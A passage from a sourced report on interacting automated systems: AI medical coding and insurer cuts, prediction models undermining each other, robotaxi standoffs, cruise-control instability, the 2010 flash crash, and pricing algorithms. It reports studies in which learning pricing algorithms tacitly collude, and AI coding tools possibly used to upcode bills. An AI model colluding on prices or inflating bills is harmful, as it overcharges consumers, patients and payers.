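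The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA) has an obvious interest in blaming the hospitals, because its member plans pay these bills. *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) reports that Hashmi nonetheless conceded there may be "an element of correct coding", but thought it more likely that technology was helping hospitals to upcode, or bill for more complexity than they should. BCBSA's own report, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, which covers about 62 million members, attributes only about a fifth of a 9% rise in inpatient costs per member to coding, or a little under two percentage points.

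A month before the September estimate, the American Hospital Association (AHA) attributed more intensive coding to an ageing population, more chronic disease and the movement of simpler cases out of hospital wards (*Fact Sheet*, 2026). As evidence, AHA cites a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are. But the index depends on how billing codes categorise each patient, so it would also rise if hospitals merely coded more thoroughly. AHA also has its own interest in the dispute, because it represents hospitals. It accuses insurers of using automated tools to cut payments without reading the medical records, then often reversing the cuts on appeal. It says many of the same insurers describe their members as sicker when this increases the insurers' income.

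Companies that sell the coding tools, however, say that their products correct years of incomplete documentation and that the real problem is the billing system (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*).

There is less independent evidence, and it points to a smaller effect. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 doctors who adopted AI scribes at the University of California, San Francisco, with 867 who did not. The study covered about 1.2 million outpatient visits and measured billing in relative value units, the points that determine how much a doctor's service earns. Adopters billed 1.81 more units a week relative to the others, worth about $3,044 a year per doctor, and insurers denied their claims no more often.

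Much of that increase probably came from seeing more patients. Adopters had 0.80 more visits a week but billed only 0.04 more units per visit. For a doctor with 20 visits a week, the increase per visit would add 0.8 units, less than half of the total increase. Holmgren and colleagues caution that doctors chose whether to use a scribe, and that the data cannot separate upcoding from accurate coding or additional care. The data end in April 2025, before Cigna's automatic reductions began, so adopters may have faced extra denials since then.

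A second analysis, by the market intelligence company Trilliant Health, found more intensive outpatient coding at six large hospitals and health systems after they adopted AI scribes, according to TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*. Some increase was likely anyway, because the share of complex office visits had been growing for a decade, according to PHTI. In July 2026 GAO still called the overall effect on spending uncertain. Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health plan to use Medicare claims to work out how much of any change comes from more visits and how much from more intensive coding.

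### How insurers' countermeasures affect other hospitals

A coding tool could raise bills even if insurers used no AI, so the $942 million does not measure interaction failure, even if hospitals were entitled to none of it. The harm that depends on both sides' systems comes from the insurers' response.

PHTI reports that some insurers have begun to reduce payments across the board, and warns that this may hurt providers that never adopted the AI tools. Suppose two clinics treat similar patients and each bill $100 per visit. Clinic A buys a coding tool, and its average bill rises to $110. The insurer's software detects the rise in total costs and cuts all payments by 5%. Clinic A then receives $104.50 per visit, while clinic B, which changed nothing, receives $95. The insurer pays almost the same total as before, but clinic B has a reason to buy the tool too, which would prompt another cut.

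Hospitals without AI documentation tools are disproportionately small, rural or independent, according to PHTI, so these losses may fall on those least able to afford them. Dai and colleagues expect the early adopters' advantage to shrink as insurers adjust. Later adopters would then face lower rates without having had a period of higher income. It is unclear how far insurers have adjusted. PHTI says that their methods vary and are poorly documented, and that several insurers have paused, delayed or withdrawn such policies after providers opposed them and state regulators scrutinized them.

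If the insurer instead cut only claims that the notes did not support, clinic B would keep its $100, but clinic A would also keep its extra $10 if its notes were accurate. PHTI's participants therefore generally favoured changing the prices of medical services, because even accurate coding raises spending when it moves more visits into expensive categories.

### Sharing the insurer's criteria during the visit

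Some companies are trying to prevent disputes by showing doctors the insurer's criteria before they submit a request. PHTI gives the example of a doctor who requests 18 sessions of physical therapy when the guideline supports 12. Usually, the insurer might deny the request several days later, and the two sides would start exchanging documents. With a real-time system, the doctor learns during the visit that 12 sessions may qualify for immediate approval, and what information the insurer would need to consider the other six.

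The most striking results come from Optum Rx, which manages prescription drug benefits and tried a system of this kind with the Cleveland Clinic hospital group. It reported 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials caused by missing information. However, Optum Rx was assessing its own product, and fewer appeals do not necessarily mean lower total costs. PHTI describes the current projects as narrow and not yet ready for wide use.

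The results are plausible for disputes about paperwork. If a request lacks a test result, notifying the doctor immediately helps both sides, because neither gains from a denial followed by a successful appeal. The system can also notify a doctor that the insurer considers a drug unnecessary, but the doctor may still disagree.

Differences between insurers make the idea hard to extend. Four large American insurers together require prior authorisation for more than 5,000 procedure codes, but PHTI reports that all four require it for only 3% of those codes. The insurers also define medical necessity differently. A hospital that builds a connection to one insurer's criteria must therefore still learn the others'. A federal rule will require many publicly funded plans to let providers look up requirements and receive decisions electronically by January 2027. Workshop participants pointed out that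 the rule standardises the exchange of information but lets each insurer set its own criteria.

Sharing exact criteria also carries a risk for the insurer, because a hospital's software could use them to write justifications more easily. Participants worried that AI-written justifications could lead to more approvals and higher spending. The insurer would save on paperwork but might pay for more treatment. Whether it gains overall depends on how many of the additional approvals are for care that patients need, which the pilot's figures on appeals and denials do not measure.

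### Prediction models that make each other's forecasts outdated

AI systems in a hospital can interfere with each other even though they work for the same hospital and have compatible goals. *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022; final journal version 2023) simulated what happens when doctors act on several models' predictions. It used records of 130,000 critical care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston, none later than January 2020. The models were conventional statistical ones that used measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory results, and the study predates the AI that hospitals use for notes and billing.

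One experiment involved two models that made predictions for the first five days after admission to intensive care. One predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and the other predicted death. If a warning from the kidney model leads the doctor to change the patient's drugs and fluids, the death model's prediction is still based on measurements from before the change, so it may no longer be accurate.

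The simulated doctors acted on predictions in random order, with no central record of which other models were in use. Whenever they acted on one model's prediction, the simulation counted the other model's prediction for that patient as invalid. The researchers defined effective accuracy as the number of valid, correct predictions divided by the total number of predictions. The table gives their results for the New York patients:

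| Share of correct warnings acted on | Invalid kidney predictions | Kidney model's effective accuracy | Invalid death predictions | Death model's effective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.49 |
| **10%** | 118 | 0.44 | 141 | about 0.49 |
| **75%** | 5,841 | 0.33 | 6,962 | 0.35 |

Accuracy was low from the start because the researchers set both models to catch 90% of the patients who would deteriorate, which produces many false alarms. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports losses of 1% to 28% in the journal version. The models hardly affected each other when doctors acted on one warning in ten, and the large losses occurred when doctors acted on three quarters of the warnings.

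These losses depend on a strong assumption. Once a patient was treated for one condition, Vaid and colleagues counted the other prediction as invalid by definition, without observing whether it had become wrong. At the 75% rate, the invalid predictions amount to 25% and 30% of the simulation's 23,053 predictions, very close to the 25% and 28% falls in effective accuracy. The accuracy figures therefore largely reflect how often the simulated doctors acted on one prediction before using another. On a real ward, many of the older predictions would still be correct. A patient with severe heart and lung failure, for example, may remain in great danger after a change in kidney treatment. The simulated doctors also responded to false alarms, and the simulation included a dummy third model, so the kidney and death models may not account for the whole loss.

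In another experiment, the team tested a model for predicting deaths that a hospital builds when a model for predicting kidney injury is already in use. The training records contained 1,074 deaths, 404 of which followed a kidney injury. The researchers assumed that the kidney model's warnings would prevent some of these deaths. For the case where half of its correct warnings succeeded, they changed 185 deaths to survivals in the records. The new death model was therefore trained on records of patients who had looked gravely ill but lived, and the records didn't show that an earlier warning had saved them. It raised false alarms for 46 of every 100 survivors, compared with 37 when the kidney model had not been in use.

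The later model performs worse as a result, but the same assumption implies 185 fewer deaths. Most hospitals would accept the additional false alarms in exchange. If nobody recorded which patients the first model helped, however, a hospital might blame the later model for its poor performance or retrain it on still more of the altered records.

Vaid and colleagues recommend recording when a prediction changes a patient's care and rerunning every relevant model after each such change. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* acknowledges that collecting new data each time can be costly or impractical. A hospital has authority over all the models on its wards, whereas neither side in a billing dispute controls both sides' systems. The hospital may still need help from its suppliers because, according to Vaid and colleagues, vendors of electronic health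 records often install models without any means of auditing their use. Records of which predictions doctors followed would also let a hospital measure how often an outdated prediction turns out to be wrong, which was an assumption in the simulation.

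## Can vehicles built by different companies coordinate on the road?

On 25 October 2026, three driverless taxis from different companies blocked one another on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, with parked cars on both sides. One belonged to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and another to Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary. The third was a Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals.

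Press accounts disagree about what happened next. *誰會讓路？*, in the Chinese-language American newspaper World Journal, says the Cybercab and the Waymo were heading in the same direction. The Cybercab was stuck behind a parked car, so the Waymo took the open lane and met the Zoox coming the other way. The Zoox crept backwards until a parked car blocked it, while the Waymo kept approaching even though it had room to steer past. 610 KONA's *3 Austin Texas Cybercabs “Fight” for Position on Busy Street* also says the Waymo passed a stopped Cybercab before it met the Zoox. But *无人驾驶名场面！* (2026), a user's post on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, says the Cybercab reversed.

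According to World Journal, the video ends before the cars get free. None of the three articles quotes the companies. It is therefore unclear how long the standoff lasted, whether remote staff ended it, and why the Waymo kept advancing.

The remedy depends on the cause. World Journal repeats a guess by viewers that the Waymo's software mistook the front of the Zoox for its back and treated it as a car to follow. This is plausible, since a Zoox looks much the same at both ends, but only the companies' data could confirm it. If the guess is right, the error was in Waymo's system alone, and Waymo can correct it without Zoox. If each car recognised the other and waited for it to give way, the failure was miscoordination, as in the earlier example of two cars on a road too narrow for both.

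A second standoff followed in early November. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) relies on posts and photographs by Chase Dowling, who was riding in the Cybercab. Dowling said that a Waymo turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane and ended up nose to nose with the Cybercab, while another Waymo came up behind. If so, one car's ordinary driving error started the standoff, and the second Waymo, without doing anything wrong, made it worse by preventing the Cybercab from backing away.

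Standoffs also happen within a single fleet. In December 2025, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street* reports that two of them had bumped while turning around, and that one backed away after a worker opened its door. In Miami Beach, two Waymos sat still at an intersection until one turned right, according to Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection*. Waymo designed all of these cars and could have tested them together, so separate development does not explain either case. Separate development may still make a standoff harder to fix, because Waymo can change how both cars behave when both are its own, but only its own car when the other is a Zoox.

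Separately built cars can also adjust to each other's awkward moves without any agreement, as human drivers do. Infobae's *En video* (2026) describes footage in which a Tesla robotaxi stops completely for a Waymo that swings wide into its lane. In another clip, a Tesla brakes at night for a car from Avride, a smaller rival. Tesla chose these clips to promote its safety record, so they do not show how often such encounters go well.

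### A robotaxi hits a delivery robot

On 27 December 2024, a Waymo robotaxi hit a Serve Robotics delivery robot at an intersection in West Hollywood, California. TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024) describes a video in which the robot crosses the street at night, reaches the kerb, backs up a little and heads for the ramp before a Waymo turning right hits it. Waymo said that the robot had paused at the kerb before moving into the turning lane, and that the car braked hard and had slowed to 4 mph at impact. The collision damaged neither machine, but they stayed stuck together for about a minute.

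Waymo told TechCrunch that its software had correctly identified the robot as an inanimate object. The software is more cautious around pedestrians, especially children, than around objects. Less caution is reasonable around an object that stays still, such as a rubbish bin, but a delivery robot can start moving again by itself. The label may therefore have been the wrong basis for predicting what the robot would do, although Waymo did not say that it affected when the car braked.

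Serve said that a remote supervisor was controlling the robot, its usual practice at crossings, but did not say how the supervisor or the robot's sensors had interpreted the approaching car. Since a person may have chosen the robot's movements, the collision is weak evidence about how two AI systems interact.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 881* lists both companies' navigation systems, but an automatic classifier filed the case under "lack of capability or robustness". That label suggests a weakness in one system, so a researcher searching by category for interaction failures could miss it. Waymo and Serve told TechCrunch that they had been in touch to avoid a repeat, but neither gave a clear answer about who would be liable for more serious damage.

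### How small slowdowns grow along a line of cars

Older driver assistance systems offer better measurements than the robotaxi videos. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed but slows the car when it gets too close to the one ahead. Each system only has to follow one car safely, but a line of cars using these systems can turn a slight slowdown into a traffic jam.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, approximate the behaviour of these systems with the equation:

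acceleration = *k*<sub>1</sub>(*s* − *η* − *t<sub>h</sub>v*) + *k*<sub>2</sub>Δ*v*

Here *s* is the gap to the car ahead, *v* is the car's own speed, and Δ*v* is how much faster the car ahead is moving. The desired gap is *η* + *t<sub>h</sub>v*, a fixed distance plus one that grows with speed. The constants *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub> set how strongly the car responds to an incorrect gap and to a difference in speed. In practice, the sensors report the gap and the other car's speed after a short delay.

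Suppose the first of three cars in a lane slows from 60 mph to 55. The second car responds slightly late, so the gap between them shrinks. If the gap is now too short even for 55 mph, the second car must drop below 55 for a while to restore it. The third car then has to respond to a bigger slowdown than the second car did.

A line of cars is string stable if disturbances shrink as they pass from one car to the next, and string unstable if some disturbances grow. If every car amplifies a slowdown by 10%, the slowdown after ten cars is 1.1<sup>10</sup>, or about 2.6, times its original size. A 5 mph slowdown becomes 13 mph at the tenth following car and almost 34 mph at the twentieth. (Real amplification depends on how quickly the speed changes, so a car may damp a gradual slowdown and magnify a sudden one.)

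Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 models from two carmakers. They drove each one behind a lead car that made planned speed changes, fitted the equation to the results, and found all seven string unstable. They then put seven cars of the same model in a line behind a leader. A 6 mph slowdown grew to 25 mph, an average increase of about 23% per following car, and the cruise control in the last car switched off.

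*Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019) found the same instability in a luxury electric saloon, as did a 2014 experiment it cites. None of this shows how the robotaxis of 2026 would behave in a line. Human drivers also cause jams in the same way.

The seven cars in the line were identical, so the problem did not come from combining different companies' designs. Mixing designs could even help. If half the cars amplify a disturbance by 10% and the other half damp it by 10%, one car of each kind together multiply it by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and it slowly fades. Gunter and colleagues cite an experiment on a ring-shaped track in which a single automated car eliminated stop-and-go waves among the others.

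Carmakers need not test every combination of cars to prevent this failure. One car following another was enough to reveal the instability in all seven. In this simple model, if every car damps disturbances of every kind, any line of them will too, regardless of who built them. A regulator could therefore set a limit on amplification and let each company test its own cars against it. The narrow street in Austin is a harder problem because whether one car should go or wait depends on what the other does.

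### Conflicting orders in the air and on the road

Aviation learned to settle such conflicts partly through a disaster. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane collided above Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both planes carried TCAS, a collision-warning system. When two planes are on a collision course, their TCAS units exchange radio messages so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

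The TCAS units coordinated correctly at Überlingen, directing the passenger jet to climb and the cargo plane to descend. But an air traffic controller in Zurich, who had noticed the danger late and could not see the TCAS orders, had just told the passenger jet's crew to descend. They obeyed the controller and the cargo crew obeyed TCAS, so both planes descended. The TCAS orders would have separated the planes if both crews had followed them. The controller's order would probably have worked too if the cargo plane had stayed level.

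International rules and airline manuals had not made it clear enough which order took priority. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, then stated explicitly that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller contradicts it. The agency did not need to merge air traffic control with the cockpit equipment to set this priority. Engineers later improved TCAS's ability to reverse its orders when one of the planes does not comply.

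Roads have similar rules for some conflicts. In the US, the first car to reach a four-way stop goes first, and a police officer's directions override a traffic light. But a rule works only if the car's software can recognise when it applies. The Austin Chronicle quotes Austin police lieutenant William White as saying that driverless cars were complying more with traffic signals than with the officers directing traffic.

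The narrow street has no equally simple rule. Human drivers settle who gives way with a wave, a flash of the headlights or a few feet of reversing, and they can usually tell whether the other driver has understood. A law could require whichever car has the closer passing place behind it to reverse, but the two cars might estimate the distances differently and would then need a way to compare their estimates.

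Unlike planes, cars can stop, which makes collisions less likely and standoffs more likely. Standoffs usually only cause delays, but they can be worse when emergency crews need the road. The Austin Chronicle also reports that a Waymo drove into a fire scene in October 2025, backed over a hose and stayed stuck after the hose filled with pressurised water. Only one driverless car was involved, but two blocking each other could obstruct firefighters just as badly.

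### Messages between vehicles

The closest road equivalent of the TCAS radio link is vehicle-to-vehicle messaging, which lets cars exchange information directly. A broader version, vehicle-to-everything or V2X, adds equipment such as traffic lights and roadside computers. A standard from the engineering body SAE International divides cooperation between vehicles into four classes. The examples in this table apply them to the Austin street:

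| Class | What the message does | Possible use on the narrow street |
|---|---|---|
| **Status-sharing** | Gives a car's position, speed or view of the road | Confirms which way the Zoox is facing |
| **Intent-sharing** | Announces a planned movement | The Zoox announces that it will reverse 20 feet |
| **Agreement-seeking** | Proposes a joint plan | The Waymo offers to pull into a gap if the Zoox waits |
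| **Prescriptive** | Lets an authorised body direct certain cars | A roadside computer orders the Waymo to stop |

Status messages would have helped if the Waymo had misread the Zoox's direction, but would have done little if both cars had seen the scene correctly and chosen incompatible actions. They are more useful when a car is hidden round a corner, or for cruise control. Gunter and colleagues report that connected cars achieved string stability in experiments, even with human drivers in the line, but that no carmaker was selling such a system in 2019.

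The United States has been slow to adopt vehicle messaging. The Federal Communications Commission reserved radio spectrum for it in 1999, then in 2020 gave more than half of that spectrum to Wi-Fi and similar uses. The Department of Transportation proposed in 2016 to require messaging equipment in new cars, but withdrew the proposal in 2023.

One obstacle is that the equipment does little for its first buyers. If 10% of cars have it and cars meet at random, only 1% of meetings involve two equipped cars. At 50%, the figure is still 25%. Robotaxi companies have an easier task, because a few firms control thousands of cars and could equip whole fleets at once.

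Vehicles built by different companies would need a common language to coordinate. *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language* (2025) points out that carmakers use different sensors and software, so their outputs may be incompatible. One car may describe nearby objects as boxes while another produces a map of which spaces are occupied. Even two models with the same design can represent a scene differently if their training data differed slightly, and combining their outputs directly can produce unexpected behaviour.

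*CoSafe* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests the prescriptive approach in simulation. It starts with two driverless cars whose planned paths cross at an intersection without traffic lights. A safety program in each car can stop it in time to prevent a collision, but each car may then wait for the other indefinitely. *CoSafe* adds a roadside computer that receives every participating car's plan and predicts the next three seconds. The computer checks for collisions, missed stop signals, deadlocks and needless stops, and sends new, compatible paths only to the cars at risk.

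In simulation with seven different driving systems, the design reduced safety violations by 88% on average and raised the cars' driving scores by 70%. Companies would not have to rewrite their driving software, but they would have to share their cars' plans, convert their cars' view of the road into a common format, and let an outside computer override their software. These are large concessions for rivals, and the simulation could not test whether companies would make them. Remote staff can sometimes resolve a standoff instead, although a power cut overwhelmed Waymo's operators with requests, according to Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026).

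### What robotaxi crash rates can show

Waymo has built a strong safety record despite the lack of messaging. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death.

An independent analysis of older data gives a similar result. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group. Until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report even trivial bumps, so the researchers read each incident description and judged whether an ordinary driver would have reported it to the police. Counting only those crashes, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than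 human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81%. In Austin, the overall crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers', but the sample was small. Waymo's more recent figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there.

*Are robotaxis finally here?* (Domonoske, 2026) points out that the comparison includes drunk, tired and reckless drivers, and some safety experts would prefer to compare robotaxis with careful or professional drivers. Even so, the record is strong evidence that a separately developed driving system can share the road safely with millions of people who have no radio link to it.

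Waymo's improvement over human drivers is smallest in the crashes most likely to depend on someone else, because careful driving gives a car less protection from the car behind it. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than estimated for human drivers, but only 48% fewer injury crashes in which one vehicle hit another from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos hit the car in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

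These figures are much weaker evidence about how rival robotaxis interact. Most of the miles were driven among humans, and only about 8% of Waymo's total was in Austin. Waymo shared some streets with rivals in the earlier years, including Zoox and the now-closed Cruise, but its published crash types do not separate collisions with other robotaxis. A standoff without contact also does not count as a crash.

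The totals could hide a large difference between how often robotaxis crash with each other and how often they crash with human drivers. Suppose one in every 1,000 vehicles that a Waymo meets is a rival robotaxi, and that these meetings are ten times as likely to end in a crash as meetings with human drivers. Waymo's rate of crashes with other vehicles would rise by only 0.9%, which is too small to notice. If one in ten vehicles were a rival robotaxi, the rate would rise by 90%. If robotaxis instead avoided each other perfectly, the benefit would also be too small to notice until they became much more common.

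Tesla had 42 driverless cars registered in Texas in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Most of that growth came after the period covered by Waymo's published data. According to IIHS, companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo published its driverless mileage for the period IIHS studied. To measure the risk of crashes between fleets, researchers would need mileage from every company, a record of which crashes involved two driverless vehicles, and an estimate of how often such vehicles meet.

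## What have automated trading and pricing shown about interacting algorithms?

Financial exchanges keep the kind of records that robotaxi researchers lack. A futures exchange logs every trade, the accounts on both sides and the order of trades within each second, so investigators can reconstruct a failure almost moment by moment. Finance therefore offers some of the best evidence of how separately built systems fail together. But the best-documented crash, in 2010, involved older automation, and most of the evidence on algorithms that learn comes from simulations.

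### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. The staffs of two federal regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). It traces the crash to the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors use E-minis to bet on the stock market as a whole or to protect themselves against a fall.

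Investors were already nervous that day. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it owned. Its algorithm was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Such a rule usually keeps a large seller inconspicuous because it sells faster when trading is heavier. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size by the same company had taken more than five hours.

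The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. They soon wanted to sell what they had bought, but few other buyers were left, so they traded contracts among themselves. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

These trades created a feedback loop, because the fund company's algorithm treated them as a sign of a busy market. Suppose that other investors trade 20,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the algorithm sells changes hands *m* times within the minute. If the volume in one minute is *V*, the volume in the next is 20,000 + 0.09*mV*. The table shows where this leads:

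| Times each contract changes hands (*m*) | Volume per minute settles at | Algorithm sells per minute |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | about 22,000 | about 2,000 |
| **5** | about 36,400 | about 3,300 |
| **10** | 200,000 | 18,000 |
| **12** | no limit | rises until the order is complete |

This loop's gain is 0.09*m*, which exceeds one when *m* is above about 11. Volume then grows at an increasing rate, as the two booksellers' prices did when their combined gain exceeded one. The table's figures are hypothetical, but volume per minute during the real crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, so a rule to sell 9% of volume would sell nearly eight times as fast.

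By 2:45:28, offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place until the exchange reopened the market with an auction. The price then steadied and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

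The fund company's algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause. It sold the other 40,000 while the price was rising, so the crash must have depended on the number of willing buyers as well as the size of the sale.

The fall spread to the stock market as some traders bought cheap E-minis and sold the corresponding shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Many of these orders came from ordinary investors, and the exchanges later cancelled the trades.

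### Did the fast traders cause it?

CME disputed the official emphasis on the large sale. In a reply quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), it said the 75,000 contracts sold were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume during the sale. It also called the sale legitimate and consistent with market practice.

Volume is a poor measure of how much selling a market can absorb. If two fast traders pass one contract back and forth ten times, they add ten to the volume without finding anyone who wants to keep it. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) measured holdings instead. They used records from more than 15,000 accounts over four days and identified 16 high-frequency traders by their behaviour on the three days before the crash. This gave them a baseline and kept unusual behaviour during the crash from affecting who counted as a high-frequency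 trader.

In the published version, Kirilenko and colleagues report that the high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. They and the slower market makers, who also buy and sell throughout the day, never held more than 6,000 combined. The fund company was trying to sell more than 12 times that many, so most of the contracts had to go to other investors, who would buy only at lower prices or if they could sell shares elsewhere at the same time.

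Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the fast traders followed much the same pattern during the crash as on the previous three days. Their usual strategy could still make a fall worse. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that fast traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. When a price was about to move, fast traders often took the last few contracts available at the old price before slower traders could react. On a calm day, this only brings the move forward by a few milliseconds, but during a steep fall it uses up the remaining offers to buy and hastens the next drop.

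This account differs from the official one mainly in emphasis. The two are not independent, because the official report drew partly on an early draft of the paper. Outsiders have had little chance to check either account. According to the 2014 version of the paper, the CFTC shut off academic access to the relevant data after the first results appeared.

The crash is nevertheless strong evidence that separately built systems can fail together while each follows its usual rules. The official report and Kirilenko's team both describe unrelated algorithms setting off a cascade that none of them would have caused alone. The crash is weaker evidence that only joint design could have prevented the failure, because the fund company could have set its algorithm to stop selling below a certain price without knowing anything about the other traders' software.

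### A trader's false orders

Five years later, prosecutors linked another trader to the crash. Navinder Singh Sarao, a London-based trader, had been spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can accept them. A large false order to sell makes other traders and their algorithms predict that the price is about to fall. Manheim's classification includes this pattern, in which an opponent feeds a system false data.

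According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao's program placed four to six very large sell orders, each slightly above the price at which anyone would buy. When the market price moved, the program moved the orders too, so they stayed visible to other traders but were unlikely to be filled. On the day of the crash, it changed its orders more than 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded. The orders made up 20–29% of all E-mini sell orders waiting on the exchange.

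Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, admitted contributing to the imbalance between sell and buy orders, and agreed to pay more than $38 million. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention rather than jail, partly because he had helped the government identify other cheats. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

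That caution is reasonable. Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2:40 p.m., five minutes before the pause, and those orders amounted to roughly $170–200 million of selling pressure, compared with the fund company's $4.1 billion. The court order also found that Sarao manipulated E-mini prices on at least 12 days, and the other 11 did not become flash crashes. Spoofing was therefore not enough to cause a crash, though it may have helped drive buyers away from a market already short of them. The case also shows that a cause can stay hidden for a long time, even when regulators have unusually good data. The official 2010 report described the imbalance in orders but did not identify Sarao.

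### How algorithms learn to punish price cuts

A crash is easy to notice. It is harder to tell whether rival sellers' pricing algorithms have learned to collude.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether this could happen in a simulated market with two sellers. Each seller used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The algorithm keeps a table with an estimated value, *Q*, for every action *a* in every situation *s*. Here, the action was one of 15 prices and the situation was the pair of prices that the two sellers had charged in the previous round. The table therefore had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each round, the algorithm updated one of them:

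new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best *Q* in the next situation)

The learning rate, *α*, sets how much each experience changes the estimate, and *δ* sets how much future profit counts. If the old estimate is 100, the value from the latest experience is 120, and *α* is 0.15, the new estimate is 103. The algorithms chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the one with the highest estimate.

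Calvano and colleagues tested pricing algorithms that had not been instructed to collude and could communicate only through their prices. They ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and measured profit on a scale where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is what a monopolist would earn. Average profits ended up at 70–90%. If each seller would earn $100 under competition and $200 under full cooperation, that range corresponds to $170–190.

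High profits alone do not prove collusion, because badly trained algorithms might not have learned that they could gain by cutting their prices. Calvano and colleagues therefore examined what happened after one algorithm cut its price. The rival lowered its price too, both prices stayed low for a while, and then they gradually returned to their earlier level.

As in the repeated advertising contest between two retailers, the prospect of retaliation makes undercutting unprofitable. But here the retaliation is temporary, so a single price cut does not end the cooperation for good. Without any concept of punishment, each algorithm only has to learn that a low price works best after a rival's cut and a high price works best when both prices were high in the previous round.

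Two checks support this explanation. When the researchers set the algorithms to give much less weight to future profit, the profit gain fell from more than 80% to 16%, close to the 12% that could result from rounding prices to the nearest available option. In about half the sessions of a representative experiment, each algorithm had found the best possible response to the other's strategy, so neither could have earned more by changing its own. Collusion weakened with three or four sellers but remained substantial.

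The main weakness is that the algorithms took so long to learn. At middling settings, their behaviour took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, equivalent to more than 2,300 years of daily price changes or about ten days of changes every second. Costs, customers and the rival's software would have to stay much the same throughout. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that they chose algorithms that learn slowly and that the timescale is an open issue. However, prices began to rise well before the end. Companies could train their software in a simulated market before using it, but the software would then have to cope with real rivals whose software had trained differently.

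### German petrol stations

Germany's petrol stations provide evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017, and Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to their margins (the difference between the price of fuel and its cost to the station) in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.

Assad and colleagues did not know which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became widespread. Stations that adopt it may differ from others, for example because they expect their market to become more profitable. To reduce this problem, the researchers used adoption decisions at each brand's headquarters, which are less likely to depend on conditions at one local station.

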